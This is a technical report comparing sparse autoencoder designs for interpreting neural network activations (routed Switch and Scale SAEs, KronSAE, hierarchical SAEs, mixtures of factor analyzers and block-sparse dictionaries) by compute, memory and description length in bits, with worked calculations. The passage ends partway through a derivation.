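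Near-copies below this threshold also matter. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts, Mudide and colleagues matched each direction in one expert to its nearest neighbour in another and averaged the similarities. The average was above 0.2 for every pair of experts, and 0.2 is roughly the value for random blocks of the same size from a TopK SAE. The experts specialize only moderately, since some pairs were very similar, though one expert had little in common with most of the others.

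These measurements support the explanation but don't show how much of the gap it accounts for. To find out, one would have to replace the duplicates with new directions and measure the error again. Mudide and colleagues leave such methods to future work.

Duplication may also affect the interpretability scores. For 1,000 random directions, a language model read a description of each direction and predicted whether it would be active on a given passage. FLOP-matched Switch SAEs scored about as well as TopK SAEs. With width-matched Switch SAEs, the language model correctly identified more of the passages where a direction was active, but it also wrongly predicted activity on more of the passages where the direction was inactive. Mudide and colleagues think this happens because the duplicates tend to be frequent features, which are easy to detect but also easy to predict where they are absent.

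### What the two comparisons can establish

In the FLOP-matched comparison, the Switch SAE differs from the TopK SAE in both its routing and its larger dictionary. With 8 experts it has 196,608 directions, against 24,576 for the TopK SAE. Its lower error shows that routing is a way to add directions with little extra compute. It doesn't show that each direction is more useful, and the width-matched results suggest that each is less useful. The comparison also leaves out the eightfold increase in storage and in the number of directions that need labels, and the extra bits needed to pick a direction from a longer list.

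The width-matched comparison measures what is lost by restricting each activation to one expert's directions. It does not account for the compute the Switch SAE saves, which a user could use to train a larger dictionary or to train on more data.

FLOPs are also an imperfect guide to elapsed time. Mudide and colleagues expect large speed-ups when each expert runs on its own GPU, but a FLOP count leaves out the time spent sending activations to the right GPU.

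### Letting several experts work together

If using one expert per activation forces the experts to duplicate directions, using several might avoid the duplication. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a design called Scale SAE. The router picks the e most probable experts. A single TopK step then selects directions across all of them, so one expert may supply most of the active directions and another only a few. The reconstruction is the sum of the experts' outputs, each weighted by that expert's router probability.

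Scale SAE also uses feature scaling, which multiplies each encoder vector's deviation from its expert's average encoder vector by 1 + ω, where ω is learned. Xu and colleagues describe the average as a low-frequency component and the deviations as high-frequency ones, by analogy with image filters. They find that ω always becomes positive. Ordinary training could reach the same encoder vectors without this step, so any benefit must come from making good encoders easier to find.

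Xu and colleagues trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 with the same web text as Mudide and colleagues. At L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, Scale SAE had 37%, 42% and 43% lower squared error than the next-best model. They report 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier routed SAEs, with redundancy again measured by counting directions that have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another direction. On a set of biomedical questions, Scale SAE's loss recovered was close to the TopK SAE's, slightly lower at L0 values of 4 or less and higher at 8 or more. Scale SAE also had the best automated interpretability scores.

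Xu and colleagues describe the comparison as strictly FLOP-matched. Every model used the same L0 and scored 768 directions per activation, but the models differ in other ways. The totals below also include the router's scores.

| Model | Directions in the dictionary | Directions scored | Router scores | Total scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale SAE, 8 of 256 experts | 24,576 | 768 | 256 | 1,024 |
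| Scale SAE, 4 of 128 experts | 24,576 | 768 | 128 | 896 |
| Scale SAE, 2 of 64 experts | 24,576 | 768 | 64 | 832 |
| Switch SAE, 1 of 32 experts | 24,576 | 768 | 32 | 800 |
| TopK and Gated SAEs | 768 | 768 | 0 | 768 |

The TopK SAE has only as many directions as the activations have dimensions, and one thirty-second as many as Scale SAE. Scale SAE's win over it is therefore similar to the FLOP-matched win in the Switch SAE paper, with an even larger difference in width. The Switch SAE is a much better control because it has the same width and L0 as Scale SAE. Scale SAE with 256 experts still does 28% more arithmetic than the Switch SAE to encode an activation. With 64 experts it does only 4% more, so that version is the fairest test.

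The Switch baseline has a problem, however. Xu and colleagues found that it did no better than the TopK SAE with 768 directions, but Mudide and colleagues trained a Switch SAE with the same number of experts and directions that did only slightly worse than a TopK SAE with 24,576 directions. Both results seem unlikely to hold on the same activations, because a TopK SAE normally improves a great deal with that much extra width. The activations may have been different, since Xu and colleagues don't say which part of layer 8 they used, and Switch SAEs do worse on MLP and attention outputs. The baseline may also have been poorly trained, since their single-expert models trained unstably.

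At the duplication rate that Mudide and colleagues measured, redundancy can't be the main reason for the Switch SAE's poor result, although Xu and colleagues blame it. Removing 10% of the 24,576 directions would still leave about 22,000 distinct ones, nearly 29 times as many as the TopK SAE had. Redundancy could explain the result only if this Switch SAE had far more duplicates.

A simpler explanation for the benefit of activating several experts is that they offer more combinations. A Switch SAE with 32 experts has 32 possible sets of 768 directions to choose from. With two of 64 experts active, there are 2,016 possible pairs, and an activation that combines two unrelated topics can use a different expert for each. Xu and colleagues found that going from one active expert to two made a large difference, but adding more helped little. In a related analysis, they kept the total at 64 experts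 and varied the number active. If this test used the same design, the second expert also doubled the number of directions scored, and part of the improvement may have come from the extra compute.

The experts did not fully specialize. For the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, one expert supplied directions for plural nouns, plants and fruit, while another supplied two directions for the company Apple.

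### Other ways to make encoding cheaper

An encoder can also do less work without routing, by building the scores of many directions from a smaller number of dot products. KronSAE, introduced in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), divides the dictionary into h heads. Each head computes m scores of one kind and n of another, and each pair of a score u of the first kind and a score v of the second defines one direction. The direction's strength is √(uv) if both scores are positive and zero otherwise. The encoder therefore needs h(m + n) dot products to score hmn directions. With 1,024 heads and m = n = 4, it needs 8,192 dot products for 16,384 directions.

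KronSAE is a useful control for routing because its decoder keeps its full size and any activation can still use any direction. Kurochkin and colleagues cut encoder FLOPs by more than 40% and lost less than 1% of explained variance. They trained KronSAE and the baseline on the same number of tokens, so KronSAE reached this result with less compute as well as fewer parameters. A router can save much more compute, but the two methods can be combined. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Switch SAE with 8 experts kept its accuracy in most settings when each expert used the KronSAE encoder, and improved in some.

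*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) introduces a hierarchical SAE that saves compute in the same way as routing and uses the savings to add detail. It has an ordinary dictionary of general "parent" directions, each with its own small dictionary of "child" directions in a low-dimensional subspace. A parent for dogs might have children for different breeds. The SAE evaluates children only for active parents, and only one child per parent can activate. Trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, it explained more variance than TopK SAEs and did less damage to the language model's predictions.

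Scoring the parents accounts for most of the arithmetic, so Muchane and colleagues call the extra compute negligible, but the extra storage is substantial. Suppose there are 16,384 parents, 32 of them active, and each has 64 children in a subspace of 8 dimensions. On Gemma, the children would add about 3% to the compute needed to encode and reconstruct an activation, but the model would have about nine times as many parameters as the parents alone. The code would also contain up to 64 coefficients instead of 32, so a comparison with an ordinary SAE should allow for the additional coefficients.

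### When parameters are the scarce resource

The claim that routing performs better at fixed compute assumes there is enough memory to store the extra experts. On Gemma, 8 experts with 65,536 directions each have 2.4 billion parameters in total, about as many as the language model. At four bytes per parameter, they take up 9.7 GB, compared with 1.2 GB for the ordinary SAE. Training needs several times more memory because the optimizer stores additional values for each parameter.

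If memory allows only 24,576 directions on GPT-2 but compute is plentiful, the width-matched comparison applies, and the TopK SAE does better. Training the Switch SAE for longer wouldn't change this, because Mudide and colleagues found that Switch SAEs need more directions than TopK SAEs to reach the same error even when both train to convergence. This disadvantage grows with the number of experts but shrinks as the dictionaries get larger, so it may matter less at the sizes that need the most compute.

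Whether the MFA beats the SAE at fixed compute depends on the shortlist. On Gemma layer 18, the MFA with 32,000 components has slightly less error than the SAE, but it needs more than five times the arithmetic if it evaluates every component. With a shortlist of 100, it would need only half as much arithmetic as the SAE and would do better at fixed compute, provided the shortlist almost always includes the components that matter. By the earlier estimate, an MFA with only as many parameters as the SAE would still do slightly worse.

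## Measuring description length in bits per activation

Description length measures how many bits a model needs to describe an activation. Parameter counts measure the model's size and FLOPs measure its computation, but neither measures the length of its descriptions. An SAE that uses 64 directions for an activation gives a longer description than one that uses 16, and picking 16 directions from a list of a million takes more bits than picking them from a list of a thousand. Description length can also include the size of the dictionary and the error of the reconstruction, so in principle it can compare models that differ in all of these at once.

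Comparing models by description length comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data.

### A sender, a receiver and a shared decoder

Suppose a sender wants to give a receiver close copies of N activations. The receiver has neither the network nor the encoder. The sender transmits the decoder once, then sends a short message for each activation. The receiver uses the decoder to turn each message back into a vector. Statisticians call this a two-part code.

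The encoder adds nothing to the description length, because only the sender uses it. A design with a separate encoder stores twice as many parameters as one that reuses its decoder as the encoder, but the two have the same description length if they produce the same codes.

The copies can be approximate. The distortion δ is the squared error the sender may leave in each direction. Without this allowance, the message could be infinitely long, because a real number can have infinitely many digits.

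Take a dictionary of G blocks with b directions each, of which ℓ blocks are active for any one activation. (The main text of the block-sparse paper writes b and k for the last two, and its appendix writes k and ℓ.) An SAE is the case b = 1. Fel and colleagues add up four costs for each activation:

L = log₂ C(G, ℓ) + L(coefficients) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N

The receiver has to know the support, which is the set of active blocks. There are C(G, ℓ) = G!/(ℓ!(G − ℓ)!) possible sets of ℓ blocks out of G, so specifying one by number takes log₂ C(G, ℓ) bits. For 2 active blocks out of 4, there are 6 possible sets, so the support takes 2.6 bits. For 16 out of 8,192, it takes about 164 bits.

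**Coefficients.** A coefficient with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits. This formula comes from encoding the same coefficient for n activations together. The n values form a point in n dimensions, and when n is large this point almost certainly lies within or very near a ball of radius √(nσ²). The receiver's copy may be off by √(nδ), so the sender needs a list of points whose surrounding balls of radius √(nδ) cover the large ball. The ratio of the volumes is (σ²/δ)^(n/2), so naming one point on the list takes (n/2) log₂(σ²/δ) bits, or ½ log₂(σ²/δ) per activation. A coefficient with variance 64δ takes 3 bits, and cutting δ to a quarter adds one more.

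If σ² is smaller than δ, the sender can leave the coefficient out and use no bits for it, because the receiver's best guess, the average, is already accurate enough. The formula is exact for Gaussian coefficients in the limit of long messages. Other distributions with the same variance need no more bits, and some need far fewer. For example, a concept that lies on a circle occupies only a ring in its plane, but the formula counts the bits for a Gaussian cloud that also fills the middle. The formula therefore overstates the number of bits needed for blocks that hold curved concepts.

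In a block, the coefficients may be correlated, so Fel and colleagues rotate them to uncorrelated axes first. If block g is active for a fraction p_g of activations and its rotated coefficients have variances σ²_gj while it is active, the average cost is

L(coefficients) = Σ_g p_g Σⱼ ½ max(log₂(σ²_gj/δ), 0)

**Residual.** The active blocks leave part of the activation out. If this residual is larger than the tolerance, the sender has to correct it. Its covariance has d uncorrelated axes with variances λₐ, and the same argument gives

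L(residual) = Σₐ ½ max(log₂(λₐ/δ), 0)

These bits make the copy accurate, but they explain nothing, because no named part of the dictionary stands behind them.

**Dictionary.** The receiver needs the subspace that each block spans. Its b directions contain bd numbers, but b² of these only select one basis among many for the same subspace, so b(d − b) remain. With N activations, one can typically estimate a parameter only to within an error proportional to 1/√N. Stating it more precisely would be a waste, and about √N distinguishable values take ½ log₂ N bits. The share of one activation is

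L(dictionary)/N = Gb(d − b) log₂ N / (2N)

When N is large, storing another direction in the dictionary adds almost no bits per activation. The support term still grows, since there are more directions to choose from.

### MDL-SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this way of counting to SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had earlier taken a similar approach, using older dictionary-learning methods on synthetic data. The researchers projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and tried to recover the original directions. They then used histograms of the entries in the codes and the dictionary to estimate the total information in the two. Dictionaries with the true number of directions gave the best trade-offs between error and information, though the researchers described this result as preliminary.

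Ayonrinde and colleagues start from a rough upper bound for an SAE with M directions,

L ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ M)

where B is the number of bits for each coefficient. They apply it to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 with 25,000 directions and an L0 of 65. With B = 7, it needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per activation. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1, and for this they give 13,993 bits. That figure seems to be a mistake. Naming one such sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits, so their own formula gives 2,006. They appear to have multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. The SAE still has the shortest description of the three.

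The comparison with the raw activation is less convincing, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this slightly unfair, but it accounts for most of the difference. By the Gaussian formula, raw activations with the same 7% error would need at most 768 × ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1,473 bits, and fewer if some dimensions vary more than others. On the other side, the bound overstates the SAE's cost. It specifies the 65 directions in order, although their order carries no information, and counting unordered sets saves 302 bits and brings the total to about 1,100. The SAE's advantage over the raw activation would then be at most about 370 bits, not 4,000. (These corrections are this report's own arithmetic, and the 1,473 bits assume ideal coding, while the SAE's 7 bits per coefficient do not.)

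Their experiment used images of handwritten digits from MNIST rather than network activations. They trained SAEs of different widths and L0 until all had a squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Then they rounded the coefficients as coarsely as they could without noticeably raising the error, which left about 5 bits for each nonzero coefficient. The description length was the sum of the entropies of the rounded coefficients, with zero as one of the possible values, so it covered both which coefficients were nonzero and what their values were.

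The shortest description came from an SAE of intermediate width and sparsity. Ayonrinde and colleagues plot its width and L0 but don't give the values. The SAE's directions resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower SAEs with a higher L0 learned small fragments and used most of their bits on coefficients. Wider SAEs with a lower L0 learned something close to whole digits and needed more bits to specify which directions were active.

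*Interpretability as Compression* required every SAE to meet the same error tolerance and did not count the bits needed to encode the remaining error. It also left out the decoder. The forum version explains that this assumes a dataset large enough to make the decoder's share negligible. That is reasonable for the GPT-2 SAE, since its 19 million decoder entries would add 2.6 bits per activation over 100 million activations. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. At ½ log₂ N bits per parameter, where N is the number of images, a decoder with 1,000 directions would add about 104 bits per image, and one with 10,000 would add over 1,000. Including the decoder would have made the widest SAEs look even worse, and it might have moved the optimum towards a narrower one.

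The sparser of two dictionaries can also have the longer description. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. An SAE can learn two directions, one for each feature, or three, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second option always has a lower L0, because one direction replaces two when both features are present. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the other, L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19. But the description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, because it has to encode whether each of three directions is active instead of two. If A and B always occur together, the extra direction halves the description length.

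They found a similar result for hierarchies. If the sender mentions "bird" only after "animal" is active, the code is shorter than with separate directions for birds and for other animals, although L0 is higher. They mention dictionaries whose directions switch on in groups as an especially interesting case.

A short code can still be hard to understand. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress activations much further, but nobody could then interpret one coefficient without looking at all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that the explanation of a whole code be the sum of the explanations of its parts. They also measure length as a sum over features, so they don't count any savings from features that tend to occur together.

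### The block-sparse sweep

In the block-sparse study, Fel and colleagues tested grouped directions on activations of image patches from the final layer of a DINOv3 model with d = 768. They chose b from nine values between 1 and 32, G from 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768, and ℓ from 8, 16, 32 and 64. They dropped configurations with more than 160,000 directions or more than 400 active coordinates, which left 288 across the three designs. All runs used the same learning-rate schedule and three passes over the data.

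The Grassmannian design has no separate encoder and keeps the directions within each block orthonormal. The free-decoder design is called "vanilla". The third design, Group Lasso, uses a penalty instead of a fixed number of active blocks, so Fel and colleagues compare it at the average number of active blocks.

They estimated the residual variances on held-out activations, and the firing rates and coefficient variances on a separate pool. They set δ to 1, 5, 10 or 20% of a reference variance shared by every configuration. The main results use 20%, an error that they found classification and segmentation could tolerate.

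| Design | Block dimension with the shortest description |
|---|---|
| Grassmannian | 2 to 4 |
| Free decoder | 1 to 3 |
| Group Lasso | larger than in the other two designs |

For the Grassmannian design at 20% distortion, at every combination of G and ℓ, some block dimension b above 1 gave a shorter description than b = 1. The best b fell as G grew. Fel and colleagues report that blocks also gave shorter descriptions than single directions in the other designs and at the other distortion levels. This can't be true of every curve for the free decoder, because the SAE (b = 1) sometimes gave the shortest description. Fel and colleagues add that the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, and that only the direction of the effect is reliable.

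At b = 1, the free-decoder design is closer to an ordinary SAE than the Grassmannian design is. The Grassmannian design at b = 1 is an SAE with a tied encoder, and tying may hurt single directions more than blocks. Fel and colleagues instead attribute the free-decoder result to the decoder's ability to spread a concept's structure across separate directions. Under either explanation, blocks have a smaller advantage over the SAEs that researchers normally train than the Grassmannian curves suggest.

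A second measurement, stable rank, does not depend on bits. A block's stable rank is 1 if its coefficients vary along a single axis and b, the block's number of dimensions, if they vary equally along all axes. The average stable rank levelled off at about 3, even in blocks with 16 dimensions, and Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average. They also report effective rank, which gives more weight to the smaller axes. At b = 16, it was 0.6 to 0.66 of b for the Grassmannian and free-decoder designs, or about 10 dimensions. So a typical block has a few dominant axes and several weaker ones, and how many count as part of the concept depends on the measure.

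### Which SAE the blocks were compared with

Fel and colleagues call the support term the most important of the four. With Gb directions and ℓb of them active, an SAE needs log₂ C(Gb, ℓb) bits for this term, while a block dictionary of the same size needs only log₂ C(G, ℓ). The saving is real, but their curves don't show it because each curve varies b with G and ℓ fixed, which keeps the support term constant.

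Model size changes along each curve. Increasing b from 1 to 4 with G = 8,192 and ℓ = 16 expands the dictionary from 8,192 to 32,768 directions and raises the number of active coordinates from 16 to 64. Only the dictionary and coefficient terms account for this growth. The curves therefore show that the larger model's smaller residual saves more bits than its extra coefficients and directions add, but they do not isolate the benefit of grouping the directions.

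This doesn't invalidate the comparison. Description length already accounts for model size, so the SAE and the block design can differ in size as long as the SAE can take the size that gives it the shortest description. On the grid, this condition holds for the Grassmannian design. Whichever G and ℓ give the SAE its shortest description, some block design with the same G and ℓ has a shorter one. But the SAEs on the grid stop at 32,768 directions and an L0 of 64, while the block designs go up to 131,072 directions and 384 active coordinates. If the best SAE is at the edge of its range, a larger one might have a shorter description.

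For the blocks, the cap on total directions also rules out any b above 4 at G = 32,768, so an optimum of b = 4 there would be at the edge of the grid.

A smaller bias comes from how the estimator combines the second and third terms. It computes the residual from exact coefficients, but the receiver gets rounded ones. If the rounding errors are independent, each active coordinate adds up to δ to the squared error of the copy. With 64 active coordinates, this adds at most 64δ, or 8% of the 768δ that the tolerance allows across all dimensions. With 384, it adds at most 50%. The estimator therefore allows somewhat less accurate copies for the models with the most active coordinates.

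### Holding the total number of directions fixed

Changing only the block size, while keeping the total number of directions and active coordinates fixed, isolates the effect of grouping. The grid contains four such configurations, each with 32,768 directions and 64 active coordinates, but Fel and colleagues don't report the comparison. The figures below for the number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active are this report's own calculations.

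| Block dimension b | Blocks G | Active blocks ℓ | Support cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 64 | 664 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 32 | 330 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 16 | 164 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 81 |

The dictionary term is almost the same in all four rows, and the coefficient term changes only with the variances, so the comparison depends mainly on the support and residual terms. Grouping shortens the support term by 334 bits at b = 2 and 500 bits at b = 4, but it restricts which directions can be active together. When the active directions are chosen optimally, a block dictionary therefore can't reconstruct more accurately than an SAE that uses the same dictionary without groups.

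The saving would offset a much worse reconstruction. If every residual direction has a variance above δ, multiplying the unexplained variance by f adds 384 × log₂ f bits. The 334 bits saved at b = 2 would offset a 1.8-fold increase in unexplained variance, and the 500 bits saved at b = 4 would offset a 2.5-fold increase. Under this accounting, fixing the number of directions would probably favour blocks more strongly than the published curves do, and might favour larger blocks.

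However, log₂ C(G, ℓ) assumes that all sets of active directions are equally likely, which inflates the bit count of an SAE in particular. Suppose a tenth of the directions account for half of all activity. A code that gives shorter codewords to frequent directions would then save about 0.74 bits for each active one, or 47 bits for the SAE with 64 active and 12 bits for the design with 16 active blocks. A code that also exploits which directions tend to be active together could save far more. In the extreme case, where the SAE's directions always switch on in the same groups of four, a code based on those groups would need no more bits for the support than the block dictionary does. Part of the blocks' advantage on the support term therefore comes from using a code that ignores regularities in the SAE's activity. To determine how large a part, one would have to measure which directions occur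 together and build a better code from the results.

### How δ, N and coefficient precision change the ranking

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the settings. Activations have 768 dimensions, each with variance 1, and δ = 0.2 and N = 100 million. The residual is equally large in all dimensions, and the active coordinates share the explained variance equally. The shares of variance explained are assumed. The first two codes have the same G and ℓ, as on one of the published curves. The third has the same number of directions and active coordinates as the second. The fourth uses no dictionary, so everything is residual.

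| Code | Variance explained | Support | Coefficients | Residual | Dictionary | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small SAE, 16 of 8,192 directions | 0.70 | 164 | 59 | 225 | 1 | 448 |
| Blocks of 4, 16 of 8,192 blocks | 0.80 | 164 | 179 | 0 | 3 | 346 |
| Large SAE, 64 of 32,768 directions | 0.85 | 664 | 182 | 0 | 3 | 849 |
| No dictionary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 892 | 0 | 892 |

The block code is the shortest. It meets the tolerance without any correction, while half of the small SAE's message encodes the residual. The large SAE reconstructs best, but at this tolerance the extra accuracy doesn't shorten its message. The next table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

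| Setting | Small SAE | Blocks of 4 | Large SAE | No dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 448 | 346 | 849 | 892 |
| δ = 0.3 | 219 | 327 | 830 | 667 |
| δ = 0.05 | 1,232 | 1,178 | 1,521 | 1,660 |
| δ = 0.01 | 2,143 | 2,144 | 2,487 | 2,551 |
| N = 1 million | 510 | 592 | 1,096 | 892 |
| 7 bits for every coefficient | 501 | 615 | 1,115 | 892 |
| Smooth formula | 731 | 731 | 1,160 | 993 |

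With a looser tolerance of 0.3, the small SAE no longer needs a correction, and it uses fewer bits than the blocks because it sends a quarter as many coefficients. Its disadvantage also disappears with a very strict tolerance, because once every variance is above δ, cutting δ to a quarter adds one bit for each of the 768 residual directions and one for each active coordinate. Each such cut therefore adds 48 more bits for the blocks than for the small SAE. The blocks use fewer bits only between these extremes. Fel and colleagues found an advantage for blocks at all four of their distortion levels, so real activations may favor blocks more than this example does, at least at the 1% level.

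The comparison depends just as much on N, the number of activations. In the example, the small SAE gives a shorter description than the blocks if N is below about 1.9 million, because the blocks' larger dictionary then adds more bits than their smaller residual saves. Fel and colleagues don't state the N they used. If it was the number of patches in the ImageNet-1k training set, about 250 million, even their largest dictionaries would add less than 6 bits per activation, so the sweep would have had almost no penalty for extra directions. That is appropriate if the aim is to describe all those activations, but the work for a person who has to name the directions doesn't shrink as N grows.

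Coefficient precision affects the comparison because the block code sends four times as many coefficients as the small SAE. At this tolerance, the Gaussian formula gives about 2.8 bits per coefficient, or 179 bits for the block code. With the 7 bits per coefficient that Ayonrinde and colleagues assumed for GPT-2, the block code needs 448 bits for its coefficients, and its total description becomes longer than the SAE's. A fixed precision uses bits on digits that the tolerance doesn't require, so it is better to derive the precision from δ, or to round until the error rises, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did for MNIST.

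The last row of the table uses the version of the formula that Fel and colleagues actually computed, which replaces ½ log₂(σ²/δ) with ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) so that the result doesn't change abruptly as a variance crosses δ. The two agree for large variances. But when a variance equals δ, the smooth version gives half a bit instead of zero, so 768 such directions add 384 bits. In the example, this turns a lead of about 100 bits for the blocks into a tie. The smooth formula gives the exact number of bits needed for a more accurate copy, with error σ²δ/(σ² + δ) instead of δ. The bit count therefore keeps falling as the residual shrinks, even after the reconstruction has met the tolerance. On real activations, this could favour either method, depending on how much the larger blocks reduce the part of the residual below δ.

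In every row, the blocks have a shorter description length than the large SAE, which has the same number of directions and active coordinates. In the first setting, they could explain as little as 48% of the variance and still match it. This result depends much less on δ, N or precision than on the assumption that all supports are equally likely.

All the published block-sparse measurements come from one layer of one vision model. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a mismatch if applied directly to language, and Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, likewise expect different domains to need different designs. The best block dimension for a language model could therefore be quite different from the best one for this vision model. A mixture also uses bits differently to specify its support, because it allows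 only one active block.

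## Counting the bits that name the chosen component

To describe an activation with an MFA under hard assignment, the sender names one component and gives the activation's R coordinates within it. Naming one of 32,000 equally common components takes 15 bits. For an SAE with 65,536 directions and an L0 of 50, naming the support takes log₂ C(65,536, 50), or 586 bits. Including the cost of routing therefore removes very little of the mixture's advantage in code length. Whether the mixture has the shorter description overall depends much more on its reconstruction error, which is usually larger and which the sender has to correct. (Bit counts in this section are this report's own arithmetic unless the text attributes them to a source.)

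### The entropy of component use

The sender can save bits by giving common components short labels and rare components long ones. If component k describes a share πₖ of the activations, the ideal label for it has −log₂ πₖ bits. That is about 10 bits for a component that describes one activation in a thousand and 20 bits for one in a million. The average over all activations is the entropy of component use:

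H = −Σₖ πₖ log₂ πₖ

The entropy is largest, at log₂ K bits, when all K components are equally common. For mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, this maximum is about 10, 13 and 15 bits. Doubling the number of components raises it by only one bit.

Shafran and colleagues start training with equal mixture weights and don't report the final weights. On Gemma-2-2B they are probably very unequal. As the number of components grows, more of Gemma's components become narrow, covering one specific token or pattern, such as the word "in". Word frequencies differ enormously, so the frequencies of such components should too. Under Zipf's law, the second most common component would be used half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The entropy for 32,000 components would then be 10.5 bits instead of 15, a saving of less than 5 bits, which is negligible in a message of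 several hundred.

Labels of unequal length save fewer bits in a Switch SAE, because its balancing loss pushes the router to use all experts equally. With 64 experts, naming the chosen one therefore takes close to the maximum of 6 bits.

### Routing inside a sparse dictionary

Routing can shorten the message even though it adds a label for the chosen expert. If 32 of a dictionary's 65,536 directions are active, identifying which are active takes 394 bits without routing. If the same directions are divided among 64 experts with 1,024 each, naming the expert takes 6 bits and identifying 32 active directions within it takes 202, for a total of 208.

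The label saves bits because the sender gives its 6 bits once for all 32 directions, while with the flat dictionary the sender in effect repeats them for every direction. With N experts, the saving is about (L0 − 1) × log₂ N bits, or 31 × 6 = 186 here. The receiver doesn't need the router's probabilities. A Switch SAE multiplies the chosen expert's output by that expert's probability, but the sender can multiply the coefficients by it before sending them.

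The next table keeps 65,536 directions and an L0 of 32 and varies the number of experts.

| Experts | Directions per expert | Routing bits | Bits to pick 32 directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 65,536 | 0 | 394 | 394 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 3 | 298 | 301 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 6 | 202 | 208 |
| 512 | 128 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

In the last row, each expert has 32 directions and uses all of them, so the sender has no directions left to pick. This is a mixture of 32-dimensional subspaces, much like an MFA whose components all have the same centre. From the flat dictionary to the mixture, the number of bits needed to specify the support falls steadily as the model allows fewer combinations of directions.

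Fewer combinations usually mean a larger error. Mudide and colleagues' results for 8 experts at equal width and an L0 of 64 allow a rough check of whether the bits saved by routing outweigh the bits added by the larger error. Routing saves about 190 bits here. As before, multiplying the unexplained variance by f adds (d/2) × log₂ f bits if every residual direction has a variance above the tolerance.

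| Activations | Extra unexplained variance with routing | Extra residual bits | Support bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 18% | 93 | 190 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 28% | 136 | 190 |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 22% | 112 | 190 |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, residual stream | 15% | 238 | 190 |

Routing shortens the description in the three GPT-2 cases but lengthens it on Gemma, even though Gemma has the smallest relative increase in error. Gemma's activations have three times as many dimensions, so the same relative increase takes three times as many bits to correct. The published figures are rounded to three decimals, but the rounding is too small to reverse any of the four results. A looser tolerance could reverse the Gemma result, because the sender would have less of the residual to correct.

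Specifying the support takes more bits when a second expert is active. One version of Xu and colleagues' Scale SAE activates two of 64 experts. Naming the pair takes 11 bits and picking 32 of their 2,048 directions takes 234, for a total of 245 bits, 37 more than with one expert. On GPT-2, a 6.5% reduction in unexplained variance would offset those 37 bits. Xu and colleagues found a large benefit from the second expert, so the extra bits are probably worthwhile.

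As with blocks, part of the saving comes from assuming that all supports of the flat dictionary are equally likely. If the directions that are active together in a flat SAE mostly come from one cluster, the sender could name the cluster first and save many of the same bits without training a router.

### Sending soft responsibilities

Under soft assignment, the code contains a responsibility and R coordinates for every component, because a Gaussian density is positive everywhere and so no responsibility is exactly zero. For an MFA with 8,000 components of rank 10, this comes to 88,000 numbers, or 704,000 bits at 8 bits each. Sending the 2,304 numbers of a Gemma activation directly would take only 18,432 bits at the same precision.

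Fel and colleagues found the same problem when they compared MFAs with the Grassmannian block design by description length. The full MFA codes were long because they were dense. Keeping only the largest component made them much shorter and had little effect on R², the share of variance explained.

This result isn't strong evidence that hard assignment is harmless for language model activations. The figure's caption doesn't name the dataset, but the figure is in the appendix on synthetic data, so it probably uses those data. Each synthetic point is a sum of 4 out of 128 known shapes in 128 dimensions. An MFA can't represent such sums well, and even with soft assignment its R² levels off near 0.47. A model that fits this badly has less accuracy to lose when we remove components.

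On these data, the MFA's short label probably wouldn't be enough to make its whole description shorter. The free-decoder block design did best with 256 blocks of 4 directions and 4 active blocks. Naming the active blocks takes 27 bits, while naming one of 256 MFA components takes 8. But the MFA's R² of 0.47 leaves 53% of the variance unexplained, and at a tolerance of 20% the correction takes about 90 bits if the residual is the same size in every dimension. The block code also needs 12 more coordinates than an MFA of rank 4, but it would still be shorter if each extra coordinate took less than about 6 bits and the block code's own residual were within the tolerance.

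The sender could also use a few components instead of one or all. With two of 32,000 components of rank 10, the message takes 197 bits (29 for the labels, 8 for the split between the components and 160 for the coordinates), against 95 for a single component. On Gemma, the second component would need to reduce the squared error by about 6% to offset the extra 102 bits. This might be worthwhile for activations that lie between two regions, but not for those where one responsibility is almost 1.

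### Why the likelihood already includes the choice

An MFA's likelihood also provides a description length. A probability density p(x) gives a code in which x takes −log₂ p(x) bits, plus a constant that depends on how finely the sender rounds x. This length already includes the routing bits, so we don't need to add them separately.

The definition of responsibility implies that πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) = rₖ(x) p(x). Taking logarithms gives

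−log₂ πₖ − log₂ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) = −log₂ p(x) − log₂ rₖ(x)

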